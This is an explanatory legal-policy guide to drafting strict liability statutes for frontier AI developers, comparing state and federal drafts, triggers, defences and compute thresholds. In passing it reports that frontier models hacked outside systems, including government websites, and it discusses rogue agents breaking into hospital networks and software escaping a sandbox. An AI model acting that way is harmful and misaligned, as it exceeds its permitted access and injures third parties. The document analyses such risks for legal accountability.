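# How to Draft a Strict Liability Statute for Frontier AI Developers

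## What a strict liability statute changes, and which drafts exist

Tort law is the part of civil law that lets a person who suffers harm sue whoever caused it for money, called damages. In the United States it is mostly common law, which state judges made case by case, and a legislature can change any part of it by statute. Since 2025, legislators in Rhode Island, New York and Congress, along with one advocacy group, have drafted statutes that would make frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, strictly liable for certain harms their models cause. Strict liability means a developer would pay for those harms even if it had taken reasonable care. No state has enacted such a statute, so all of the wording could still change.

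### What a victim must prove today

Under negligence, the ordinary rule in tort law, a defendant pays only for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The victim has to identify a precaution that a reasonable person would have taken and show that it would have prevented the injury. *Testimony of Professor Gabriel Weil* (2025), given to a Rhode Island House committee, illustrates how narrow this inquiry is with the example of a driver whose SUV hits a pedestrian. Courts ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to pedestrians or whether a small sedan would have done. In AI cases, Weil, a law professor, expects a court to ask whether the developer left out some well-established safety technique, but probably not whether anyone should have released the model at all.

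This matters for frontier AI, Weil argued, because leading experts think that making powerful future systems safe will take technical breakthroughs nobody has made yet. A developer could adopt every accepted technique, release a model that still causes harm, and owe its victims nothing under negligence law. If a developer did skip an obvious precaution, the evidence is inside the company. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) emphasizes that outsiders cannot see the design, training and safety choices they would have to prove unreasonable.

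Weil doubts that products liability, the branch of tort law that deals with defective goods, would help much, although lawyers often describe it as strict. It covers only commercial sellers of products, which in his view leaves out a model that the developer gives away or runs as a service. It is strict only for manufacturing defects, where a unit differs from its design and the seller is liable however good its quality control was. Software copies almost perfectly, so such defects are rare. To prove a design defect, the victim must show that the product could have been made safer without raising its price or reducing its performance or durability too much, which is close to showing that a reasonable designer would have made it safer.

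Courts apply genuine strict liability to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, which stay highly risky even with reasonable care. For example, a quarry company that blasts with perfect care is still liable if the blast cracks a house. Under the test in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (Weil, 2024), a summary of Weil's law review article, the activity must be uncommon and must carry a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everybody involved is careful. Weil thinks a court could add the training and deployment of unpredictable AI systems to the list if the evidence of danger persuaded it. So many people use AI that a court might not consider the activity uncommon. Drafters can avoid this problem by defining the activity as the training and release of frontier models, which only a handful of companies do.

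### Why not leave it to the courts

If a court could impose strict liability without a statute, a statute needs some further justification. Weil offered one based on timing. Liability changes what a developer does only if the developer expects it before release. Courts can't credibly announce a policy in advance because they rule only on the case in front of them. If AI capabilities rise very fast, developers will make the dangerous decisions before any judgment exists to deter them. A legislature can publish the rule before developers make those decisions.

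A statute can also do things that common-law judges largely cannot, such as making insurance a condition of training a model, or allowing punitive damages (damages beyond the victim's loss) against a developer that was neither malicious nor reckless. Congress has already created strict liability by statute for the release of hazardous chemicals into the environment, a precedent that the Institute for Law & AI presented to senators.

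Some scholars have more confidence in the common law. Paul Ohm of Georgetown University told a Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that it is "flexible and adaptable enough" to carry old liability principles into new situations, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). But Ohm also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, so he evidently doesn't think flexibility is sufficient. Ketan Ramakrishnan's article for the *Yale Journal on Regulation* is more supportive of existing law, giving a qualified defence of negligence as the law's most general and flexible cause of action. This defence has some merit, because a negligence standard can tighten as safety techniques become established, and it works without a legislature having to define "frontier model". But negligence is weak at encouraging precautions that no court would think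 to demand.

### A test for any liability rule

A developer that doesn't pay for the harm its models do to outsiders will take too much risk with them. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. For some externalities, such as carbon dioxide emissions, a tax is the obvious remedy, because governments can price each ton but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular emitter. Liability suits AI better because, as Weil argued in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, the risk in any single decision at a lab is very hard to price, but a victim can often trace harm to a particular system and the company behind it.

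The test for a liability rule is then whether it makes a developer take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

Suppose a precaution costs $30 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $10 billion harm from 1% to 0.5%. This reduces expected harm by $50 million a year, from $100 million to $50 million, so the precaution is worth taking. Under strict liability, a developer able to pay $10 billion will take it, because the developer would have to pay for the harm as well as the precaution.

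Now give the choice to a firm with only $2 billion to lose. Whatever damages a court awards, the firm pays $2 billion and goes bankrupt. Its expected payments are $20 million a year without the precaution and $10 million with it. Spending $30 million to save $10 million makes no sense for the firm, so it skips the precaution. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the judgment-proof problem: someone who can't pay the damages a court would award has too little reason to be careful. In general terms:

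- The precaution is worth taking if its cost is less than the cut in probability times the harm.
- The developer takes it if its cost is less than the cut in probability times the harm or the developer's assets, whichever is smaller.

In the example, the developer needs at least $6 billion at stake before the precaution pays for itself. The richest developers have far more than that to lose, but they face the same problem with larger harms. Take a firm with $100 billion to lose and a harm of $1 trillion. A precaution that lowers the chance of that harm by a tenth of a percentage point prevents $1 billion of expected harm but saves the firm only $100 million. Weil thinks most of the expected harm from AI lies in events that would bankrupt the responsible company and exceed any plausible insurance policy, or that would leave no working court to sue in. A proposal in Lawfare lists the judgment-proof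 problem as one of three main reasons frontier companies already spend too little on safety, along with the race between them and slow regulation.

Negligence does about as well as strict liability on the same test if a court would treat the $30 million precaution as part of reasonable care. A solvent developer that skipped it would have to pay in the cases it would have prevented, which come to the same $50 million a year. The two rules differ when a court would not require the precaution, which might be holding a model back for six months or training a less capable one. Taking it would then still save the developer $50 million under strict liability, but nothing under negligence.

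The second difference is that, under strict liability, the developer still pays for the remaining 0.5% risk after taking the precaution, which costs it another $50 million a year on average. If it can't earn that much from the model, it has a reason not to release it. Strict liability likewise makes the SUV driver consider whether the trip is worth it, a question the courts wouldn't ask. But a developer's earnings may be a poor measure of what a model is worth. If a model does $200 million of good a year and its developer captures $40 million of that, full liability for the remaining risk would keep a useful model off the market. So there is a sound economic basis for the worry about chilled innovation, which critics raise against nearly every one of these drafts. How much weight it deserves depends on how much of a model's value developers capture and how large the remaining risk is.

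### The drafts

Weil is the drafts' main scholarly source. His 2024 article argued for strict liability and wider punitive damages. He testified for the first Rhode Island bill in February 2025, when he was at Touro University; by October 2026 he was at the University of Houston. He says other scholars dispute only minor points in his description of existing tort law. His prescriptions are much more controversial, he says, mostly among people who doubt either that AI could cause a catastrophe or that such a law could pass.

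The first draft came from Rhode Island, where Representative Lauren Carson sponsored H 5224 and Senator Victoria Gu sponsored its counterpart, S 358. In the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* (2025), Gu said the bill targets accidental harm, where an AI system does something harmful that its user never intended. Existing law already applies to malicious or careless users, but when the user is innocent, the victim has little hope of recovering damages from anyone. BillTrack50's *RI S0358* (2025) records that a Senate committee recommended holding S 358 for further study in March 2025 and that the bill died that June. A House bill with the same caption, H 8052, followed in February 2026. It had no Senate companion, and LegiPlex's *Rhode Island House Bill H8052* (2026) shows no action on it after its introduction.

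In New York, Assembly member Alex Bores introduced A 8833 in June 2025. The bill would make developers of covered models strictly liable "for certain injuries", according to the summary in the New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A8833* (2025).

In June 2024 the Future of Life Institute (2024), an advocacy group concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, urged the Senate to treat development of the most advanced systems as abnormally dangerous, which would subject it to strict liability. For systems one step down, it proposed a milder rule, a rebuttable presumption of negligence. Its *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), or ARCH Act, is a model state bill that drops the milder tier and applies only to catastrophes.

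The newest text is federal. Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026, according to her press release, carried by Targeted News Service. Legislators circulate discussion drafts for comment before introducing a bill.

| Draft | Date | Sponsor or origin | Content in one line | Status |
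|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhode Island H 5224 | Early 2025 | Rep. Lauren Carson | Developer pays non-users for AI conduct that would be a tort if a human did it | Did not become law; H 8052 followed |
| Rhode Island S 358 | 21 February 2025 | Sen. Victoria Gu and eight others | Senate counterpart of H 5224 | Died 20 June 2025 |
| Rhode Island H 8052 | 27 February 2026 | Rhode Island House | Successor to H 5224 and S 358 | No recorded action after introduction |
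| New York A 8833 | 9 June 2025 | Assembly member Alex Bores | Strict liability of developers for certain injuries | In the Assembly Science and Technology Committee as of December 2025 |
| ARCH Act | 24 July 2026 | Future of Life Institute | Strict liability for catastrophic harm, as an abnormally dangerous activity | Model text for any state |
| CLAIM Act | 7 October 2026 | Rep. Lori Trahan | Developer pays for harm its AI agents cause, even if it took reasonable care | Discussion draft |

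California, New York and Illinois have enacted a different kind of frontier AI law, which requires transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three. Bores was also behind New York's law (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), which passed, while his liability bill went to committee.

### Washington in autumn 2026

The CLAIM Act came during a debate over whether to rely on liability law or new rules for AI safety. AI companies had disclosed several cases in which their frontier models hacked outside systems, including government websites. The Trump administration did not want new safety rules, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argued that existing liability law would work better. Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators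 are liable for what they build and generate", as quoted in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 9 October the administration's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned developers to report incidents at once and remedy any harm, or face unspecified consequences.

This position is weakest on existing law. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found legal experts doubtful that current cybersecurity and product liability law is strong enough, and few precedents on how careful a developer has to be or on who pays when a customer's agent causes damage. The main federal hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to attribute to an AI agent acting on its own. Stanciuc reported Weil's warning that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, leaving nobody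 legally responsible. Weil argued the point at length on 30 October in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026). This evidence gives anyone who wants liability to serve the purpose of regulation, as Bessent does, a reason to want a new liability statute.

Members of Congress had offered two proposals by then, which differ on whether a victim must prove fault. Graham (2026) reported on 1 October, in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, had introduced a bill on civil and criminal liability for hacking by AI agents. Hawley had described it the day before as aimed at companies that build a product "in a reckless kind of way". Under that bill, a victim would still have to prove fault. Under Trahan's draft, as Stanciuc describes it, a developer would be liable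 even if it had taken reasonable care.

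## Choosing what triggers liability

Every strict liability statute needs a trigger, meaning the facts a victim has to prove in place of the developer's carelessness. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes the choice between strict liability and negligence as a core dispute. Drafters who choose strict liability still have to define the trigger, because no sensible statute makes a developer pay for every loss. If a model helps one shop undercut another, the second shop shouldn't be able to sue the developer for the money it loses. The drafts differ in how they separate losses like this from the harms a developer ought to pay for.

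### The human-conduct test

Bills in Rhode Island and New York base liability on how the model behaved. H 5224, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025), would make the developer liable if its model did something that would be negligence, an intentional tort (a deliberate wrong such as fraud or battery) or a crime "if undertaken by an adult human of sound mind". A 8833, the New York State Assembly's *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), uses the same words. Both bills exclude defamation.

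This resembles the rule that employers pay for torts their employees commit on the job. If a delivery driver carelessly runs someone over, the delivery company pays, however well it chose and trained the driver. The company's liability is strict, but it exists only because the driver was at fault. The Rhode Island and New York bills treat the developer like the company and the model like the driver. Both are narrower than the law on blasting, which makes a quarry pay for a cracked house even if nobody did anything wrong. If an AI system drives as well as a careful person and hits a child who runs into the road, the developer owes nothing under either bill.

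The test is practical because courts have centuries of decisions about how people should behave and hardly any about how to train a neural network. A jury can decide that breaking into a hospital's computers is wrong without hearing evidence about training methods. Rogue agents are the easiest cases because the things people fear from them (hacking, theft, sabotage) are plainly wrongful when a human does them.

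Limiting liability to harm that a careful person would have avoided works less well for accidents that a model could avoid but a person couldn't. Suppose an AI driving system kills 100 people a year, and a careful human driver would not have avoided 70 of those deaths. The developer pays for the other 30. An upgrade costing $100 million a year would prevent 20 of the 70. If each death counts as a $10 million loss, the upgrade prevents $200 million of harm a year, twice its cost. But it saves the developer nothing, because the developer isn't liable for those 20 deaths.

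There is a decent argument for not holding a developer liable when a human who did what the model did would not have been at fault. Human drivers don't pay for blameless crashes, so a stricter rule for machines could keep a safer system off the road. The argument weakens as models take on work that no human does, such as coordinating a thousand agents at once, because a court then has no human to compare the model with.

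### Proving what a model intended

Many torts and crimes depend on what the wrongdoer knew or intended, and a developer could argue that software doesn't intend anything. Both states' bills rule out that argument. If a person who acted as the model did, in similar circumstances, would have had the required state of mind, the court presumes that the model had it too.

The developer can try to rebut the presumption with evidence about the particular incident, such as logs showing that an agent emptied a stranger's account because it mistook the account for its user's. But the developer has to persuade the jury, and if the jury is undecided, the victim wins on this point. This is tougher on the developer than the default rule for presumptions in federal civil cases, which would require it only to produce some contrary evidence and would leave the burden of persuasion on the victim.

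The presumption, however, applies only to torts, while the core rule applies to torts and crimes. A victim who relies on the crime of hacking would have to prove the agent's intent without any presumption, the same difficulty victims face under existing hacking law. The victim can often plead a matching tort instead, such as interference with property, but drafters could close the gap by adding "or crimes" to the presumption.

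### Non-users, and what the user could foresee

H 5224 and A 8833 cover only injuries to non-users. This fits the externality argument for liability because a user, unlike a bystander, chooses the product, benefits from it and has some kind of contract with the seller. But neither bill defines a user. A patient whose doctor consults a model is probably a non-user, but it is unclear whether an employee whose boss makes her work alongside an agent is one too.

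The limit also excludes some prominent AI injury claims. The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) reports that the parents of Bowen Wan sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT may have told their daughter to stop taking her medication and that this led to her death. Neither bill would have covered her because she was a user of the chatbot.

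Under a second condition, the developer is liable only if neither the user nor any intermediary intended the model's conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it. An intermediary is anyone who fine-tuned the model, built software around it or otherwise modified it. So if a user orders an attack, the developer owes nothing under the statute. This matches Gu's description of the bill as aimed at accidental harm.

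The word "anticipated" creates a gap in liability. Suppose a small firm uses an agent to collect public data. The firm has read news reports of agents hacking websites, so it restricts the agent's permissions and checks its work, as a careful business should. The agent breaks into a hospital's network anyway. The firm could reasonably have anticipated a break-in, so the developer isn't strictly liable. The firm wasn't negligent, so it isn't liable either. To recover damages, the hospital must prove that the developer was negligent, which is the burden the statute was meant to remove.

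This wording would also shrink liability over time, because users can better anticipate a type of AI misbehaviour the more publicity it gets. A developer could speed up this process by listing every conceivable type of misbehaviour in its documentation. Some of those warnings would be useful, but developers would find it cheaper to respond to the statute by adding warnings than by making their models safer.

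### Two defences that add little

The 2025 bills give the developer two affirmative defences, which it has to prove. The first is that the model met the standard of care for humans who perform the same function. The second is that the injury came from a "capabilities failure", meaning that the model performed worse than its user intended or expected, but a human who behaved the same way would have committed no tort or crime. For example, a model might miss a tumour too faint for any careful radiologist to see.

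Neither defence changes much. The first fails if the victim has proved that the model acted negligently, because that already means proving it fell below the human standard. The second applies only if the conduct wasn't tortious or criminal by human standards, in which case the victim has failed to prove the core of the claim.

The first defence could let a developer escape liability for an agent's reasonable mistake when a human would be liable for the same mistake. Someone who sells another person's goods in the honest belief that they are his own still has to pay the owner, because even a reasonable mistake is no excuse for that tort. If an agent sold the wrong company's goods after an equally reasonable mistake, its developer could argue that the agent had taken as much care as any human sales agent would. The sponsors probably didn't want that argument to succeed, and limiting the defence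 to negligence would prevent it.

### What Rhode Island changed in 2026

H 8052, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), keeps the human-conduct test and the presumption about mental states but changes nearly everything else. It drops the rule that only non-users can recover, so a claim like the Wan family's would no longer fail at the first step. The family would still have to show that a human who gave the same advice would have been at least negligent.

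The new bill also fixes the problem with anticipation. The developer now avoids liability only if a user or intermediary intended the model's conduct or caused it through negligence. In the hospital example, the careful firm did nothing wrong, so the developer pays. Publicity about AI misbehaviour is no longer enough to free the developer from liability, although it may raise the level of care courts expect from users.

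But the new clause removes the developer's liability entirely when the harm is a consequence of the user's negligence. If the firm had carelessly left the agent running unsupervised over a weekend, the developer would owe nothing under the statute for the break-in, even if the model's tendency to hack contributed far more to the harm. The hospital might then have a $300 million claim against a firm worth $200,000. Courts would also have little guidance on what counts as careless use. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security told Eastland that it "remains unsettled" whether users share legal responsibility for what they instruct models to do. Developers would have an incentive to argue in each case that the user should have watched more closely.

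The change to the defences is more serious. In 2025 they were defences "to strict liability", so a developer that proved one of them could still lose an ordinary negligence case. In H 8052, each is an "absolute defense to liability, including liability under the common law or existing statutes". The two clauses were nearly redundant in 2025, but under H 8052 a developer that proved either defence would be immune from claims that victims can bring today.

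Suppose a model that reads medical scans misses a tumour that a careful radiologist could also have missed, and the cause is a software fault that the developer knew about and could have fixed in a week. Today the patient can sue the developer for negligence in shipping a product with a known fault. Under H 8052, the developer would win by showing that the model did no worse than a careful human, however careless the developer had been.

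The capability defence could do similar damage. A company might sell a model on the promise that it detects contamination no human inspector could find. If the model misses such contamination and people fall ill, the company could claim an absolute defence because a human inspector who missed it wouldn't have been negligent. It could use that defence even against a claim that it misled its customers.

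A drafting error makes the scope of this immunity unclear. Both defences refer to a "covered model or covered model derivative", terms defined in H 5224 but not in H 8052. A victim could argue that the defences therefore apply to nothing. A developer would answer that the legislature obviously meant any AI system covered by the bill. Courts usually avoid readings that leave a clause without effect, which helps the developer, but they also tend to give a narrow reading to statutes that cut back common-law rights. If the developer won, a bill meant to extend liability would reduce it for many ordinary AI products, since H 8052 isn't confined to frontier models.

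A better draft would keep the 2026 wording on user negligence, let that negligence reduce the developer's share of liability rather than eliminate it, and limit both defences to claims under the statute.

### Declaring frontier AI abnormally dangerous

Under the Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act, the legislature declares that developing, training and releasing a frontier model is an abnormally dangerous activity. The Future of Life Institute (2026) compares it to blasting, storing explosives and handling toxic chemicals. The developer is therefore liable for all catastrophic harm the model causes, regardless of how the model behaved. Catastrophic harm means at least 100 deaths or certain other large-scale harms.

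The legal idea goes back to *Rylands v Fletcher*, an 1868 English case in which water from a reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. The court held that anyone who keeps a thing "likely to do mischief if it escapes" is liable for the damage if it does. Deven Desai, a business law professor at Georgia Tech, argues in The Conversation that AI probably fits. He says a lawyer could use the doctrine against a company that loses control of software meant to stay in a sandbox, an environment isolated from other computers. He adds that the industry's admissions would strengthen such a case, including the many pages on frontier AI risks in Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing.

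Desai thinks that if a court objected that AI use is too common, lawyers could answer that rogue AI isn't available to most people. The ARCH Act makes the argument unnecessary because the legislature has already decided the point.

The ARCH Act handles autonomy in almost the opposite way from Rhode Island, where a court treats the model as if it had a mind so that it can judge the model's conduct. Under the ARCH Act, a developer can't defend itself by showing that the model acted autonomously, unexpectedly or contrary to its design, or that it had intelligence or intent of its own. Showing that a careful human would have made the same mistake is no defense either. If a model gives a power company advice that any good engineer would have given, and the advice causes a catastrophe, the developer is still liable.

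The Act also has no exception for misuse. If a terrorist uses a model to build a weapon, the victims have no claim under the Rhode Island and New York bills, but they can sue the developer under the ARCH Act. For harms on this scale, the case for covering misuse seems strong, even though it makes a company pay for somebody else's crime. The terrorist can't compensate hundreds of families, and the developer can do a lot to prevent the attack. It can train the model to refuse such requests, watch for suspicious use, guard against theft of the model or decide not to release it.

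A drafter who wants to cover misuse should say so in the text. The ARCH Act covers it only by leaving out an exception, and the harm must still be "caused by" the model. Courts sometimes hold that a third party's deliberate wrong breaks the chain of causation. In *Rickards v Lothian* (1913), a later case in the *Rylands* line, the defendant wasn't liable for a flood that a malicious stranger had caused by blocking a sink and leaving the tap on. A developer would cite cases like this to avoid liability. The statute could rule out that defense with one sentence stating that a third party's intentional misuse doesn't break the chain.

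For open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the developer is liable only for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm within five years of release. The foreseeability test is odd here because it gives an extra defence to developers that permanently give up control of their models, while those that can still monitor and withdraw theirs are liable even for harm nobody could foresee. The defence may not help developers much, since after years of public warnings about AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks, few catastrophes of those kinds would count as unforeseeable.

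The ARCH Act's declaration that frontier AI is an abnormally dangerous activity may apply more broadly than its drafters intended. It isn't limited to catastrophes, and another section preserves every other claim under state law. If a rogue agent killed five people, the families couldn't sue under the Act, because five deaths are too few. But they could bring a common-law claim for an abnormally dangerous activity and cite the declaration as support. The developer would reply that the Act's stated purpose is limited to catastrophic harm, and a court could accept either argument. A legislature that wants to leave smaller harms to negligence law should add that the declaration applies only to claims under the Act.

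### The two proposals in Congress

Trahan's CLAIM Act would make developers pay for harm caused by their AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), even if the developers took reasonable care. According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), the act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

A rule for agents covers the cases that worry Congress most and doesn't require a catastrophe. But "harm caused by an agent" is a very broad trigger on its own. It would include harm from outbidding a rival at an auction or writing an accurate but damning product review. The final text will need to limit liability to wrongful conduct, and Rhode Island's human-conduct test is the obvious candidate for doing so. The word "misconduct" in the Act's full name suggests Trahan may have something similar in mind. Drafters should also prevent developers from escaping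 liability by calling their product a model and leaving customers to turn it into an agent.

Hawley and Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act requires fault and covers only hacking. According to a Chinese-language news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), the bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could prosecute both developers and operators.

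Before the announcement, Hawley had described his target as reckless design, which usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk. A test of reasonable safeguards and "should have known" is easier for a victim to meet and much closer to ordinary negligence. Since developers already know that their frontier models can hack, most cases would be about whether the safeguards were reasonable. A developer that installed every recognised safeguard would owe nothing if its agent found a way around them. Unlike the strict liability drafts, however, the bill could send executives to prison, as Murphy emphasised. That threat can deter a manager whose company is too poor to pay damages.

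Ohm has suggested something in between. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm told the subcommittee Congress should make developers and deployers strictly liable for serious physical injury or death linked to an AI cyber incident. Consumers would get a right to sue under the hacking statute for other losses from an agent's cyberattack. This limits strict liability by type of injury, so a court wouldn't have to compare the agent with a human.

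The table applies the wordings to four invented cases. The answers are for claims under each statute alone.

| What happened | 2025 bills (RI, NY) | Rhode Island 2026 | ARCH Act, if the harm is catastrophic | Hawley-Murphy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent hacks a hospital; nobody downstream could have expected it | Developer pays | Developer pays | Developer pays | Only if safeguards were unreasonable |
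| Same, but a careful user knew it might happen | Developer doesn't pay | Developer pays | Developer pays | Only if safeguards were unreasonable |
| User ordered the attack | Developer doesn't pay | Developer doesn't pay | Developer pays, unless the court finds that the user's crime broke the chain of causation | Only if safeguards were unreasonable |
| Model running a water plant makes a mistake that a careful engineer would also have made | Developer doesn't pay | Developer doesn't pay, and may be immune from other claims too | Developer pays | Not covered, since there was no hacking |

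### Would strict liability make developers less careful?

TechNet, a trade association of technology companies, objects that strict liability removes the reason to invest in safety, because a company has little to gain from being careful if it will have to pay anyway.

Strict liability gives a developer that can afford the damages a reason to add safeguards, because a safeguard that makes the harm less likely also lowers what the developer expects to pay. Weil argues that negligence, by contrast, gives a developer no reason to go beyond well-established safety techniques.

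The objection is much stronger when the developer can't pay for all the harm. For example, a firm with $2 billion to lose might cause $10 billion in harm. A safeguard costing $15 million a year would cut the yearly chance of that harm from 1% to 0.4%.

- Under strict liability, the safeguard lowers the firm's expected payments from $20 million a year to $8 million. It saves $12 million and costs $15 million, so the firm skips it.
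- Under negligence, suppose a court regards the safeguard as part of reasonable care. A firm that skips it is liable whenever the harm occurs, because the safeguard would more likely than not have prevented it. That costs $20 million a year on average. A firm that installs it owes nothing, so it saves $20 million by spending $15 million.

The safeguard prevents $60 million of expected harm a year, but in this case the firm installs it only under a negligence rule. Under negligence, installing the safeguard removes the firm's liability altogether, while under strict liability the firm is rewarded only for the harm it avoids. So TechNet has a point about developers that can't pay in full, provided courts already require the safeguard. Compulsory insurance would be a better answer than returning to negligence, because it could restore the incentive without limiting it to established techniques.

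### Would it stop useful models?

Ramakrishnan and his co-authors object that strict liability can instead deter too much, because developers don't capture all the benefits of their models.

This is partly right, but exempting developers from liability is a poor way to fix the problem. Consider two models that each produce $200 million in benefits a year and earn their developers $40 million. Even with every sensible precaution, the first causes $50 million of expected harm and the second causes $300 million. With full liability, neither comes to market, and society loses the first model's net benefit of $150 million. With no liability, both come to market, and the second does $100 million more harm than good. Keeping full liability and subsidizing each model by $20 million would bring only the first to market.

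Someone who sees liability as a price on harm, as Weil does, should therefore prefer to reward the benefits directly rather than reduce liability, because relief from liability is worth most to the developers of the riskiest models. But none of these drafts includes a subsidy, and a government would struggle to measure the benefits it was paying for. Developers could recover part of the cost of liability by raising prices, since their competitors would face the same liability. However, they can't charge people who benefit without being customers, and foreign rivals with no assets in the United States might ignore the judgments.

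Weil could also reply by citing his view that most of the expected harm from AI lies in events too large for any company to pay for. Strict liability still deters those events too little, even if the developer captures only part of its model's benefits, so the overdeterrence objection is fairly weak against the ARCH Act. The objection is stronger against the CLAIM Act, because agents can cause many everyday losses that developers can pay for in full. A broad trigger in that act could discourage useful products, so Trahan's final text needs a careful definition of wrongful conduct more than the ARCH Act does.

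## Defining which developers and models are covered

Drafters have used four tests to decide which models and companies a statute covers: the computing power used to train the model, the cost of that computing power, the developer's revenue, and the model's capabilities.

Much of the wording used to define coverage comes from California's SB 1047, a 2024 safety bill for models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because he thought smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Rhode Island's H 5224 and New York's A 8833 copied both thresholds in 2025. California's follow-up, the transparency law SB 53, kept the 10^26 threshold, dropped the cost threshold and put heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

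| Text | Which models | Which developers |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed 2024) | More than 10^26 operations, costing more than $100 million; also large fine-tuned versions | Whoever trains such a model |
| H 5224 (Rhode Island, 2025) | The same | Whoever trains such a model |
| A 8833 (New York, 2025) | The same, without fine-tuned versions | Whoever trains such a model |
| SB 53 (California, enacted 2025) | General-purpose models above 10^26 operations | Whoever trains such a model, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue |
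| ARCH Act (model bill, 2026) | Models "capable" of catastrophic harm | Whoever controls such a model and has made a training run above 10^26 operations |
| H 8052 (Rhode Island, 2026) | Any AI system | Anyone who trains or fine-tunes a model |

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further.

### Training compute

Drafters use compute, which measures the size of the training effort, as a stand-in for danger. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for California legislators, gave the usual reason, which is that progress in AI came mostly from putting more resources into training, so the frontier models at any given time were generally those that took the most computing power.

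A developer also knows the number before it starts a training run, because it has to plan and pay for the run. This matters because liability deters only developers that expect it. When California's Department of Technology recommends new definitions for SB 53, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires it to consider how early a developer can tell that it is covered, how simple the definitions are, and whether outsiders can verify who meets them.

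Outsiders can't easily verify training compute. Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong commenter who estimates it from hardware and prices, originally estimated that the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 operations. He later concluded, in a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), that some of them had probably taken less than a third of that. A victim could get the true figure through discovery, when each side in a lawsuit hands over evidence, but would have to sue before knowing whether the statute applied. Drafters could have the statute presume that a large AI company's model is above the compute threshold unless the company produces records showing otherwise.

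Nesov revised his estimate because of a disclosure by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. Kaplan wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He also attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, which weakens the committee's reason for measuring compute.

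So neither H 5224 nor A 8833 would cover most of those models. If an agent running on an uncovered model hacked a hospital, the hospital would have to prove negligence, as it would today.

### How a compute line ages

This problem will get worse. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^26 / 6^t after t years. The last column below assumes that 10^26 operations cost $100 million and that the price of computing stays constant.

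| Years from now | Operations needed for the same capability | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | $100 million |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | $17 million |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | $2.8 million |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | $460,000 |
| 4 | 7.7 × 10^22 | $77,000 |

The rate could easily slow before the fourth year. But even if compute needs fell only threefold a year, they would be 1.1 × 10^25 after two years, about a ninth of the statutory threshold.

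A legislature could lower the spending threshold every year so that the statute keeps covering the same capabilities. On the sixfold estimate, by the fourth year it would cover anyone who spent $77,000 on training a model. Training at that price would be common, which would weaken the case for calling frontier AI abnormally dangerous, because that case rests partly on the activity being uncommon.

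A drafter has to decide whether the statute should cover whichever developers are leading at the time or any developer whose model exceeds a fixed level of danger. For catastrophic harm, a fixed level of danger seems better, since a model that can help someone make a pathogen is just as dangerous if it was cheap to train. The level should still be revised over time, because once hospitals have patched the flaws that a 2026 model could exploit, a 2028 model with the same skills can do less damage.

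### Training cost

H 5224 and A 8833 require a model to meet the cost test as well as the compute test. The cost is the price of renting the computing power used in training, at average cloud prices when training began. It leaves out salaries, data and failed experiments, and may differ greatly from what the developer paid.

A cost test can exempt university labs and small companies if computing becomes cheap, but it also exempts large developers as chips improve. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A training run just over 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours, and at $2 an hour it costs $139 million, so the statute applies. If a newer chip works twice as fast and rents for $2.50 an hour, the same run costs $87 million and the statute doesn't apply, even though the model could be identical.

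The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* would have made this worse by raising its dollar amounts each year with inflation. Neither Rhode Island nor New York copied that clause.

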